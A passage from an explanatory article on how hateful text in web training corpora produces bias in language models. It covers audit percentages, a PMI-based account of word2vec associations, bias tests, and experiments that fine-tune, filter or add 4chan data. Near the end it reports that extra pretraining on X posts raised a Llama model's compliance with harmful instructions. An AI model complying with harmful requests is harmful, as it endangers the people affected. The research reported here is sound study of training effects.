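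That counting rule penalises long documents, because each extra sentence gives the classifier another chance to flag them. The word list in the same analysis has a similar problem. It flagged 17% of documents in a collection of academic papers, the highest share of any corpus. A typical paper there has about 4,600 tokens, compared with 227 for a typical C4 page, and a paper on medicine or discrimination could easily contain a listed word.

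The share of C4 flagged as hateful depends heavily on the detector. The word list flagged 0.01% of documents, while the classifier flagged 5.75%. Google had already used a list of bad words to remove pages from C4, so a second list found little.

The amount of hateful text also depends on what the percentage counts. A caption is only a few words long, so 0.3% of captions is far less text than 0.3% of web pages. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that highly toxic documents were 2.5 times as long as the average in C4, and 3.5 times as long in the Pile, another open corpus. If hateful pages are similar, 0.3% of pages would be closer to 1% of the text.

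Audits use different categories, such as "toxic", "hateful" and "hate and violence", and detectors trained on English tweets may not work well on a German forum or a long article. A fall from 5% in one audit to 0.3% in another is therefore not evidence that the web has become less hateful or that developers have become more careful.

### What a small share amounts to

Modern training corpora are so large that even a fraction of a percent is a lot of text. Llama 3's corpus reportedly has 15 trillion tokens. If 0.3% of a corpus that size promoted hatred or violence, that would be 45 billion tokens, or about 34 billion words, roughly 340 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard and read. Even a share of 0.01% would be 1.5 billion tokens, or more than a billion words.

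Very little of this hateful text would come from notorious forums. Stormfront supplied at most 0.004% of C4's tokens, while Mendu and colleagues judged 0.3% of its pages to be promoting hate or violence. Tokens and pages aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that most of the hostile text must come from elsewhere, such as smaller sites, blogs and comment sections. Blocking the few best-known hateful sites would therefore barely change the total.

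### The corpora that nobody outside can audit

All of these audits describe datasets that outsiders can obtain. They are informative about some older models, which were trained partly on such data. Meta's first LLaMA model got 15% of its training data from C4 and another 67% from other filtered Common Crawl text, according to Gizmodo. Google's LaMDA got 12.5% of its data from C4 and half from public forums. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data behind GPT-4, citing competition.

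The developers of the leading commercial models haven't released their training corpora, and Birhane and colleagues note that the image collections behind many commercial systems are also closed. These corpora could contain less hateful content than FineWeb if their developers filter more carefully, or more if they draw more heavily on forums and comments. Outside researchers can't tell which without access to the data.

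## How does a model turn hostile posts into a learned association?

A model learns to associate a people with hostility when hostile words appear near that people's name more often than elsewhere in the training corpus. A hateful group that wrote only a thousandth of the corpus can therefore strongly influence what the model learns about a small minority if few others write about that minority.

### How embeddings store which words occur together

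The process is easiest to follow in word2vec, a 2013 program that turns a corpus into word embeddings. It starts by giving each word two lists of a few hundred random numbers, one for the word itself and one for the word as a neighbour of other words. It then processes each word in the corpus in turn, along with its neighbours, which are the words within a few places on either side.

Each time two words appear near each other, word2vec adjusts their lists of numbers to raise their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. It also lowers the first word's dot product with a few words picked at random from the corpus. If "Muslim" often appears near "attack", the increases outweigh the decreases until the dot product of those two words settles at a high value.

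Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what that value is. It depends on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) ÷ (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here w is a word and c is a neighbour. P(w, c) is the share of all word-neighbour pairs in the corpus that consist of w and c. P(w) is the share of pairs in which w is the word, and P(c) is the share in which c is the neighbour. If c is as common near w as elsewhere, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. Each extra bit of PMI doubles the ratio, so a PMI of 2 bits means the pair occurs four times as often as expected by chance.

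The derivation is short. Let x be the dot product for w and c. Let #(w, c) be the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) the number of pairs that contain each word, |D| the number of pairs in the corpus, and k the number of random words that word2vec picks for each real pair. Over the whole corpus, the upward adjustments to x add up to #(w, c) × σ(−x), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). The downward adjustments add up to k × #(w) × #(c) ÷ |D| × σ(x). Training settles where the two totals are equal. Because σ(x) ÷ σ(−x) = eˣ, that happens when

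x = ln [ #(w, c) × |D| ÷ (#(w) × #(c)) ] − ln k

The first term is the PMI, estimated from counts and using the natural logarithm instead of base 2. The second term is the same for every pair of words, so the dot product reflects how much more often than chance the two words occur together.

This is exact only if the lists are long enough to fit every pair independently. A few hundred numbers per word aren't enough, so training has to compromise, and it allows larger errors on rare pairs than on common ones. The compromise also tends to give similar lists to words with similar neighbours, even if the words never appear together, though Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that it must. If posts call a people "vermin", the list for that people's name can become more like the list for "rats", even if no post mentions both.

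### A thousand hostile sentences in a million

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 sentences. A hateful group wrote 1,000 of them, all hostile. Of the other 999,000, 10% are hostile. Five hundred sentences in the corpus name a certain minority, and the hateful group wrote 200 of those. The rest of the corpus is no more hostile to this minority than to anyone else.

| Who wrote the sentences | All sentences | Hostile | Name the minority | Name the minority and are hostile |
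|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful group | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 99,900 | 300 | 30 |
| Whole corpus | 1,000,000 | 100,900 | 500 | 230 |

The group wrote 0.1% of the corpus but 40% of the sentences about the minority. As a result, 230 of the 500 mentions are hostile, or 46%, compared with about 10% of sentences in general. Treating "names the minority" and "is hostile" as the two things that occur together gives

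PMI = log₂ [ 0.00023 ÷ (0.0005 × 0.1009) ] = log₂ 4.56 ≈ 2.2 bits

Now remove the group's posts. That leaves 999,000 sentences, of which 300 name the minority and 30 of those are hostile. Hostility is now equally common among the mentions and in the corpus as a whole, at 10%, so the PMI is log₂ 1 = 0. The association has disappeared completely, although the overall rate of hostility fell only from 10.09% to 10%. (A real filter would miss some of the posts and remove some harmless ones, which changes the result.)

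The same 200 posts would have very little effect on the association for a people whom many others write about. If 50,000 sentences named that people, and the 49,800 from outside the group were hostile at the usual rate, 10.4% of the mentions would be hostile and the PMI would be 0.04 bits.

Adding more text doesn't necessarily weaken the association either. Another million sentences, none about the minority and 10% hostile, would halve the minority's share of the corpus to 0.05% but leave the PMI at 2.2 bits. If the extra sentences were all harmless recipes, the PMI would rise to 3.2 bits, because hostility would become rarer in the corpus as a whole but not in sentences about the minority.

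What a model learns about a minority depends much more on the hateful group's share of what people write about that minority than on its share of the corpus. Audits that put hateful content at 0.3% of pages therefore can't establish how much a model will learn about, say, the Roma. That would require counting hostile and other mentions of each minority separately. The caption counts by Girrbach and colleagues come closer, with a threefold excess of crime-related words for people labelled Middle Eastern, which is a PMI of about 1.6 bits.

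The example is simpler than real training because raw text has no "hostile" labels. But hostile sentences share words such as "invaders" and "criminals", and a model can learn to associate a minority's name with many of those words at once.

### The word embedding association test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) introduced a test that many researchers use to measure such associations in finished embeddings. The test is based on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words.

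The test needs four lists of words. X and Y hold the words to compare, for instance first names common among white Americans and first names common among Black Americans. A and B hold the attributes, for instance pleasant and unpleasant words. For any word w, the association score is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

where cos(w, a) is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of w and a. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive score means that w lies closer to the pleasant words. The test then compares the two lists of names:

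effect size = [ mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y ] ÷ standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

The effect size can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if every name in X has one score and every name in Y has another. To check whether a result could be due to chance, Caliskan and colleagues shuffled the names between the lists and calculated how often a random split gives a gap at least as large.

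They ran the test on GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl. The names of white Americans were closer to pleasant words (effect size 1.41). Women's names were closer to family words and men's to career words (effect size 1.81).

These results aren't evidence that hateful groups are the source of the associations. Caliskan and colleagues repeated every test with word2vec embeddings trained on Google News and again found large, statistically significant effects. Some associations also reflect real differences. Across 50 occupations, the strength of GloVe's association between an occupation and women had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation in the United States.

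#### How few documents it takes

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) found that a small part of a real corpus can produce nearly all of the embeddings' bias score. They trained embeddings on 20 years of New York Times articles, tested them for a gender stereotype that links men with science and women with the arts, and estimated how much each article contributed to the effect size.

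Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the effect, less than 1% of the corpus, and retraining word2vec reduced the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. The new embeddings solved word analogies about as well as the old ones. Removing articles at random had almost no effect.

Most of the influential articles described the work of male scientists and engineers, and several were obituaries. They weren't hateful. Some contained synonyms of the test's science or arts words but not the words themselves, so word2vec does learn indirect associations.

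Brunet and colleagues chose the articles for their effect, so another 1% of the corpus would normally matter far less. But many of a hateful group's posts make the same point about the same people, so they aren't a random sample either.

The associations of rare words were the easiest to change, which fits the example of the minority with 500 mentions. This sensitivity to rare words is also a weakness of the test. Removing just 0.07% of the articles reversed the stereotype, partly because a few rare words such as "hers" had a large influence on the score. Trhlik and colleagues also note that scores measured inside a model correlate only weakly with bias in practical tasks.

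### Why a sentiment model marked down Mexican restaurants

In 2017, Robyn Speer, who worked on ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, described how an association in web text had affected a system's ratings of restaurants. Speer had built the system to judge how much people liked things from what they said about them, using word embeddings. When Speer ran it on restaurant reviews, it ranked Mexican restaurants lower than others, though nothing in the star ratings or the text of the reviews justified this.

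In *ConceptNet Numberbatch 17.04* (2017), Speer explained why a system that judged restaurant reviews treated the word "Mexican" as a bad sign. The system's embeddings came from web text, where people often use "Mexican" alongside "illegal" when they write about immigrants, so the two words ended up close together. Since "illegal" would be a bad sign in a restaurant review, the system counted "Mexican" against a restaurant too.

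Speer later rebuilt a similar system as a tutorial, ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, so that readers could follow each step:

1. Download GloVe embeddings made from Common Crawl.
2. Take a published list of positive and negative words.
3. Train a classifier to tell the positive words from the negative ones by their embeddings. It was right about 95% of the words that Speer had held back for testing.
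4. Score a sentence by averaging the scores of its words.

"Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04. Replacing "Italian" with "Chinese" lowered the score to 1.41, and replacing it with "Mexican" lowered it to 0.39. Because a sentence's score is the average of its words' scores, "Mexican" itself must have scored roughly eight to ten points below "Italian", which is about the gap between "world-famous" (6.9) and "undecided" (−2.8).

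The list in the second step covers words that express opinions and does not label "Mexican" as negative. The classifier used the ratings of those words to score other words by their positions in the embeddings. A recommender that ranked restaurants by these scores would put a Mexican restaurant below an Italian one even if their reviews were otherwise identical, and the Mexican restaurant's owner would lose customers because of how people on the web write about immigration.

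Speer then kept everything else the same and swapped the embeddings. To measure bias, Speer compared the scores of first names typical of four ethnic groups by their F-value, the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. The F-value was 13.0 with GloVe and 15.6 with word2vec embeddings trained on Google News. With ConceptNet's embeddings, which Speer had adjusted to weaken such associations, it fell to 3.8, and accuracy on the held-out words rose to 97.5%. ConceptNet's embeddings differ from GloVe in other ways too, so the adjustment may not explain the whole improvement, but the experiment shows that the bias in the scores depended heavily on the embeddings.

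The restaurant case doesn't show that hateful groups were responsible. Speer didn't trace the sentences that link "Mexican" with "illegal", and politicians, newspapers and ordinary commenters all write such sentences. The case is good evidence only for the third of the four steps, that a learned association changes the output.

#### The same pattern from a different cause

It's easy to guess wrong about the cause of a biased score. In ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017), Speer reported that Perspective API rated "Let's go get Mexican food" 29% likely to be toxic, against 9% for Italian food. Speer assumed Perspective was built on word2vec, but corrected this in an April 2018 postscript after hearing from the Perspective team. Speer still thought the system had learned the same biases. The team attributed the high scores for names like "DeShawn" to how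 the system handled words missing from its vocabulary.

Sentences about food can also get strange scores for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) tested some on a popular sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The classifier rated Indian food positive, but Polish food and barbecue almost entirely negative. Prejudice presumably doesn't explain the barbecue score, and the classifier also rated "Let's go eat babies" 97% positive.

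#### From a name to a restaurant

A model can also pass an association on to a recommendation without first rating anything. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation*, studied a recommender that used BERT to process a request and then chose restaurants directly. They trained it on restaurant reviews, gave it requests such as "Can you make a restaurant reservation for Alice?" with only the name changed, and recorded the top 20 suggestions.

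The recommender suggested cheap restaurants significantly more often when the name was associated with Black people. Mentioning a visit to a mosque also led to cheaper suggestions than mentioning a visit to a synagogue. The recommender had no record of the user's past behaviour, so these differences could only come from the words. The experiment doesn't show whether it learned those associations from BERT's pretraining, the restaurant reviews, or both.

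Newer language models still react to wording unrelated to the user's preferences. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026), models including Llama 3.1 recommended different numbers of Indian and American restaurants depending on the dialect of the prompt. A hostile association could affect recommendations in the same way, though the one in this study isn't hostile.

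### From neighbouring words to the next word

A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama 3 uses all the preceding words to give every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that did come next, so the penalty is largest when the model confidently predicts the wrong word.

This penalty pushes the model towards the frequencies in its training data. Suppose an opening phrase about a minority occurs 500 times in a corpus, and a hostile word follows it 230 times. If the model has only that phrase to predict from, its average penalty is lowest when it gives hostile words a total probability of 46%. A lower probability would increase the penalty on the 230 hostile sentences by more than it reduced the penalty on the other 270, and a higher one would increase the penalty on the 270 by more than it reduced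 it on the 230.

Mutual information describes this too, because the PMI formula can also take the form

PMI(w, c) = log₂ P(c | w) − log₂ P(c)

where P(c | w) is the probability of c given w. In the example, naming the minority raises the probability of hostility from about 10% to 46%, which is the same 2.2 bits as before.

Real language models stay fairly close to such counts. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 saved versions of models from different stages of training. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They tried to predict the probability a model gave to a word from three simple measures: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to that of the surrounding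 words.

These three measures explained up to 98% of the variation early in training. After the first few steps, they always explained at least half, even for the largest models. Michaelov and colleagues left toxic sentences out of their test, so their results describe how models predict ordinary text. It is reasonable to assume that models predict hostile text the same way, but the study did not test this.

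Every model they tested also went through the same stages in training. Each first learned mostly which words are common, then learned longer and longer sequences. This may be why the small model that Trhlik and colleagues trained picked up stereotypes early, while its other language skills improved more gradually.

Some of the simple associations remain in the finished model. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), Chang and Bergen found small parts of language models that predict the next word from the current word alone. Michaelov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which adding "airplane" before "I want to become a ..." made BERT more likely to fill the gap with "pilot". A minority's name could presumably make hostile words more likely in the same way.

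### What a model can do with context

In the example, every sentence that the hateful group wrote about the minority is hostile, compared with 10% of everyone else's. A model that could always identify from context which sentences the group wrote would predict hostility at those two rates, instead of at 46% everywhere. It would have learned what the group says about the minority, but it wouldn't repeat it in an encyclopedia article.

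Most texts give only partial clues to their source. When the model has only the minority's name, the chance that the text comes from the hateful group is 200 in 500, or 40%, and the best prediction for hostility is still 46%. Suppose the text then continues in a formal tone that, in sentences about the minority, is 20 times as common outside the group as inside it. The chance that the group wrote it drops to about 3%, and the best prediction to 13%.

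Larger models are better able to use such clues. Michaelov and colleagues found that, as training goes on, larger models come to rely less on short word sequences than smaller ones do, probably because they can use longer contexts.

A larger model could learn that members of a forum call a minority criminals without itself treating the claim as true. It could also represent that a post is hateful, which would help it predict the replies and, later, label such posts for a moderator. Training on hateful content could thus make a model better at recognising hatred as well as more likely to produce it.

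Context may not solve the problem, though. A politely worded post from a hateful group may contain too few clues for the model to distinguish it from a sentence in a local newspaper. A user's short question may also contain few clues about what kind of text should follow. And Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that as models grow, they continue to predict words related to the context even when those words are wrong.

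The same posts can therefore have very different effects. A model may repeat the association in almost any context, only when a prompt resembles the group's own writing, or hardly at all after post-training. The outcome depends partly on the model's size, the prompt, and what else the corpus contains about the minority.

In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) tested six current models on 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. The test measured how unevenly the models chose between options in sentences about gender, race and religion. The choices were most uneven for religion in every model and every language. German had the largest imbalances for race and religion, and Spanish for gender. The three proprietary models had smaller imbalances than the three whose weights anyone can download.

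Sun's results don't explain these differences, which could come from the training data, post-training or both. Only controlled training experiments can isolate the effect of hateful posts.

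## Does training on hateful communities make a language model more biased?

Training a small language model on one community's posts changes how it writes about different groups of people. Removing toxic sentences from a small model's training corpus makes the model less biased. Nobody seems to have tested the more common case, in which a hateful group's posts are a tiny part of a very large corpus.

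### Fine-tuning on a single community

Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, started with GPT-Neo 1.3B, an early open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of six collections of posts:

- r/WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum about trading shares and options
- several Reddit forums about cryptocurrency
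- posts and comments from all over Reddit that mention COVID-19
- r/NoNewNormal, a forum opposed to pandemic restrictions, which Reddit later banned
- Ummah, a Muslim forum
- ChristianChat, a Christian forum

Some of these communities are abusive, but none is devoted to hatred. Each copy trained on between 1.5 and 2.8 million examples, each a post with one comment. The copies had the same starting point and training procedure, so the differences between them should come from the posts.

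Wald and Pfahler then gave every model 266 prompts such as "What do you think about XYZ?", with the name of a group in place of XYZ, and collected 50 replies to each. VADER, an automatic tool, scored the sentiment of each reply from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The table shows the average scores for three religious groups, and how much higher the average was for Christians than for Muslims.

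| Model | Christian | Jewish | Muslim | Christian minus Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, before fine-tuning | 0.300 | 0.236 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.158 | 0.038 |
| r/WallStreetBets | −0.059 | 0.078 | −0.066 | 0.007 |
| COVID-19 posts | 0.012 | −0.015 | −0.013 | 0.025 |
| r/NoNewNormal | 0.119 | −0.028 | −0.018 | 0.137 |
| Ummah | 0.174 | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.031 |
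| ChristianChat | 0.316 | 0.225 | 0.080 | 0.236 |

Training on the two religious forums had opposite effects. ChristianChat nearly doubled the gap in scores between Christians and Muslims, mostly by lowering the score for Muslims. Ummah reduced the gap to about a quarter of its original size, though the model still wrote a little more positively about Christians than about Muslims.

The r/WallStreetBets model was by far the most abusive, and wrote 18 of the 20 most toxic replies in the study. Yet its gap between Christians and Muslims almost disappeared, because it wrote negatively about both. All six fine-tuned models also had a smaller gap between white and Black people than GPT-Neo did. So training on a community's posts can make a model much ruder without making it treat groups more unequally, at least by this measure. The measure may understate the r/WallStreetBets model's bias, though,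 because many of its replies were about banning someone from Reddit, and replies that ignore the question hide differences between groups.

r/NoNewNormal more than doubled the gap between Christians and Jews, from 0.064 to 0.147. Wald and Pfahler speculate that people who deny the pandemic are more likely to believe other conspiracy theories, many of which are antisemitic. They also call this the only model with an anti-Asian bias, but it scored Asian people just 0.007 below white people, which is too little to mean much. The more noticeable change is that GPT-Neo had scored Asian people 0.092 above white people, and that lead was gone.

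Wald and Pfahler acknowledge that their scoring tools were a weak point. VADER gave a strongly positive sentiment score, 0.649, to a reply that insulted women with a slur for disabled people. It also scored the r/WallStreetBets model's replies about Jewish people as more positive than its replies about the other two religious groups, but a second tool, Detoxify, gave those replies the highest identity-attack score of any model. All seven models seemed biased against the poor, perhaps only because the word "poor" counts as negative. The study is therefore good evidence that training on different communities gives a model different biases, but it doesn't reliably measure how large they are.

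*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) later used a larger model and more hostile text, training Qwen-2-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on 24,000 Reddit replies that were both toxic and persuasive. When the training prompts openly asked for such replies, the finished model's output contained less harassment than when the prompts included an unrelated instruction such as "Answer in English". A model may learn less general hostility from a toxic post if the context already accounts for the hostility. The paper measured harassment overall and didn't compare how the model treated different groups.

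### Removing toxic sentences from a corpus

Fine-tuning experiments can't show how much of a model's original bias came from hostile text. To test that, Trhlik and colleagues trained a small BERT-style model from scratch, with and without toxic sentences in its training data. The full corpus had 100 million words from sources such as speech to children, books, subtitles and Wikipedia.

Automatic classifiers labelled 3.39% of the corpus's sentences as toxic or hateful, even though its sources were child-friendly. The researchers read 200 of the flagged sentences and found that the vast majority were toxic, with some containing racist slurs.

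They measured bias with two standard tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both offer the model a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical version of a sentence, and record how often it finds the stereotypical one more probable. A model with no preference scores 50. Trhlik and colleagues averaged the two scores, and separately tested the model's grammar and basic knowledge of the world. Then they trained it on three altered versions of the corpus:

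| Change to the corpus | Effect on bias | Effect on language skills |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every toxic sentence | Significant fall | Slight fall |
| Delete as many non-toxic sentences | Much less of a fall | Same slight fall |
| Have Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences politely | Small fall | Slight gain |

The results appear as curves over the course of training, without exact figures for the change in bias.

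The second row is the control for the first. Deleting sentences shrinks the corpus, which can make a model worse at language, and models that are worse at language tend to score as less biased. The correlation between language skill and bias was 0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones, which makes sense because a model needs fairly good language skills to favor the stereotypical version of a sentence. Deleting toxic sentences might therefore have lowered the bias score just by making the model worse at language. But deleting harmless sentences reduced language skill by the same amount without the same fall in bias, so the toxic sentences must have contributed to the bias.

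The control does not rule out that the result came from removing mentions of groups rather than removing toxicity. Toxic sentences probably name groups of people more often than random sentences do, so deleting them also removes more of those mentions. Words related to Muslims made up only 0.007% of the corpus, or about 7,000 words, so losing a few hundred sentences could matter. A stricter control would have deleted harmless sentences that name the same groups.

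It's also unclear how much of the effect came from hate speech, and the corpus wasn't written by a hateful group. The classifiers labelled only 0.55% of the sentences as hate speech, so at least five in six of the deleted sentences were toxic in some other way, such as swearing or sexual insults.

#### Why polite rewriting helped so little

Rewriting the sentences worked less well than deleting them, so rude words were probably not the whole problem. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have added its own style and biases to the corpus.

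Another possible explanation is that the rewrites kept the original associations, because the researchers told Llama to make each sentence non-toxic "without changing its meaning". If a sentence means that a certain people are stupid, a faithful rewrite will still associate them with stupidity, but in politer words. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. If the second is right, a filter that catches only abusive language would leave in many of the associations made by a hateful group that writes politely.

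Bias also had sources other than toxic sentences. In another experiment, the researchers added a copy of every sentence that mentioned gender, with the genders swapped, which also clearly limited the model's bias. The results were consistent across four random starting points, which is somewhat reassuring because the method relies on single small models.

Both tests measure the probabilities a model gives to prewritten sentences. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that bias in such probabilities can differ from bias in the text a model writes, so a lower score doesn't guarantee less biased text.

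### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added hateful text to a cleaner corpus instead of removing it. The text came from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, so of the main experiments, this one is the most relevant to the question of hateful groups.

Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the proportion of 4chan from 0% to 25% in five-percentage-point steps, so the total grew from 20 to 26 billion tokens. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

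As expected, training on more 4chan data generally made the untreated model more toxic. But it also made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards, so treated models trained on some 4chan data were less toxic than treated models trained on none.

#### The geometric argument

Li and colleagues explain this result by how models represent concepts. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. A space with M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to each other. A model has to represent far more than M concepts, so their directions overlap.

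They define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of concept i. Entanglement is 0 if vᵢ is at right angles to all the other concept directions, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

Suppose the direction for toxicity has a dot product of 0.8 with the direction for medicine. Pushing the model's state 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from medicine, and the model gets worse at writing about illness. If the dot product were 0.3, the same push would move it only 3 units away from medicine, which is why less entangled concepts are easier to suppress without side effects.

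Some entanglement is unavoidable. If a model represents N concepts in M dimensions, and N is larger than M, the most entangled concept must have an entanglement of at least

√[ (N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M) ]

To test whether rare concepts are more entangled, Li and colleagues trained a tiny model with four dimensions on 12 artificial sequences, which stood in for concepts. The formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43 for this case, but the common sequences averaged about 0.8. Four sequences that were rare at first had higher entanglement, which fell towards the level of the others as Li and colleagues made these four more common.

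By analogy, a filtered corpus like C4 contains little toxic text, so a model trained on it may mix its representation of toxicity with those of unrelated concepts. Adding toxic text should separate them. The toy experiment supports the general idea, but it can't show that toxicity behaves like an artificial sequence.

Li and colleagues therefore looked inside the real models. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, to tell toxic texts from harmless ones. With 25% 4chan data in the corpus, these classifiers were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than with none. However, more heads yielded especially accurate classifiers, and those heads are the most useful for suppressing toxicity.

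#### The intervention and its price

Li and colleagues suppressed toxicity mainly through inference-time intervention, also called steering, which changes the model's internal state while it generates text. They chose 30 attention heads, found the direction in each that corresponds to toxicity, and shifted each head's output away from that direction at every step. They tried three strengths of this shift.

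They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which contains harmless and toxic statements about 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people. They also used 3,000 prompts from Gehman and colleagues' *RealToxicityPrompts*. Perspective API scored the output, and the scores are shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. "Loss" is the average penalty for errors in predicting ordinary web text, so a higher loss means a worse model.

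| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
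| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Strong steering almost eliminated the 4chan model's toxicity on ToxiGen, but it also made the model much worse at predicting text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the probability it typically gives to the correct next token fell by almost half. The same steering reduced that probability by about a quarter in the model trained without 4chan data.

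A fairer comparison uses settings with a similar loss, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean one (2.88). With these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The 4chan model's advantage is clearer with weak steering, which made it less toxic on ToxiGen than strong steering made the clean model and hardly increased its loss.

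Like steering, DPO, a common form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers, worked much better on the model trained with 4chan data. Adding that data improved the results of fine-tuning on good answers by only one or two points. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right amount for their own models by experiment.

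#### Less toxic isn't necessarily less biased

Li and colleagues measured average toxicity, which doesn't show whether the models treated Muslims worse than Christians, or whether steering reduced such differences. ToxiGen's prompts are about particular groups, so the researchers could have compared the scores by group, but they didn't report that comparison.

One of Li and colleagues' smaller experiments gives some reason for concern. They found the 50 tokens in each model's vocabulary closest to the direction for toxicity. In the model trained with 4chan data, these included "stupid", "worst", "Jew" and "Jews". In the model trained only on C4, they included "Gay". If the name of a group lies close to toxicity, pushing a model away from toxicity could also make it less likely to mention the group. Its toxicity score would improve while the association remained. Li and colleagues didn't test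 for this, and the comments they used to find the direction may have contributed to the association.

Other research suggests that suppressing toxicity can leave bias in place. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), dialect biases that models had acquired in pretraining largely persisted through several kinds of post-training. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues take nearly the opposite view from Li and colleagues. They argue that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them, which is part of the general case for filtering.

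The benefit of adding 4chan also depends on someone applying the treatment. A company can steer its own chatbot, but a developer who downloads the untreated model and fine-tunes it into a classifier starts from the version that 4chan made more toxic. That model's better internal representation of toxicity might help it detect hate speech, but it might still judge posts about different groups unfairly. Feng and colleagues tested for this unfairness in models trained on partisan Reddit posts, but not in models trained on 4chan.

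### Low-quality posts and hostile traits

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines whether social media posts can make a model more hostile in general. The researchers gave four existing models further pretraining on posts from X. One version of each model trained on "junk", meaning short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Another trained on the same amount of text from long posts with none. Every model then got the same brief training in following instructions.

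The researchers used a multiple-choice personality test that describes situations and asks what the model would do. The most striking result was for psychopathy in Llama 3 8B, where the score rose from 2.2 out of 100 to 75.7 after training on junk. But it also rose to 39.7 after training on the long, unpopular posts, and a mixture with half junk gave 29.4, lower than no junk at all. The other models changed much less:

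| Model | Before | After unpopular posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Every model scored higher on psychopathy after training on popular junk posts than after training on unpopular posts, but the difference was large only for Llama. This isn't enough to conclude that popular posts generally have a large effect on models' psychopathy scores.

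The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of hatred. The junk posts were only slightly more toxic than the others, with average scores of 0.052 and 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sets differed in length, popularity and mood too. Xing and colleagues say they can't tell which properties caused the changes, and they didn't measure bias against groups.

The safety results are more useful here because they include extra controls. The researchers gave Llama harmful instructions and scored how far it complied, from about 0 to 100. The score was 61.4 before the extra pretraining, 88.8 after junk, 83.1 after a random sample of posts from X, and 75.2 after ordinary web text from C4. Some of the damage therefore comes from further training of any kind, which can weaken earlier safety training, and posts from X add to it. Ten times as much instruction training afterwards repaired only part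 of the damage from junk.

### From a large dose to a trace

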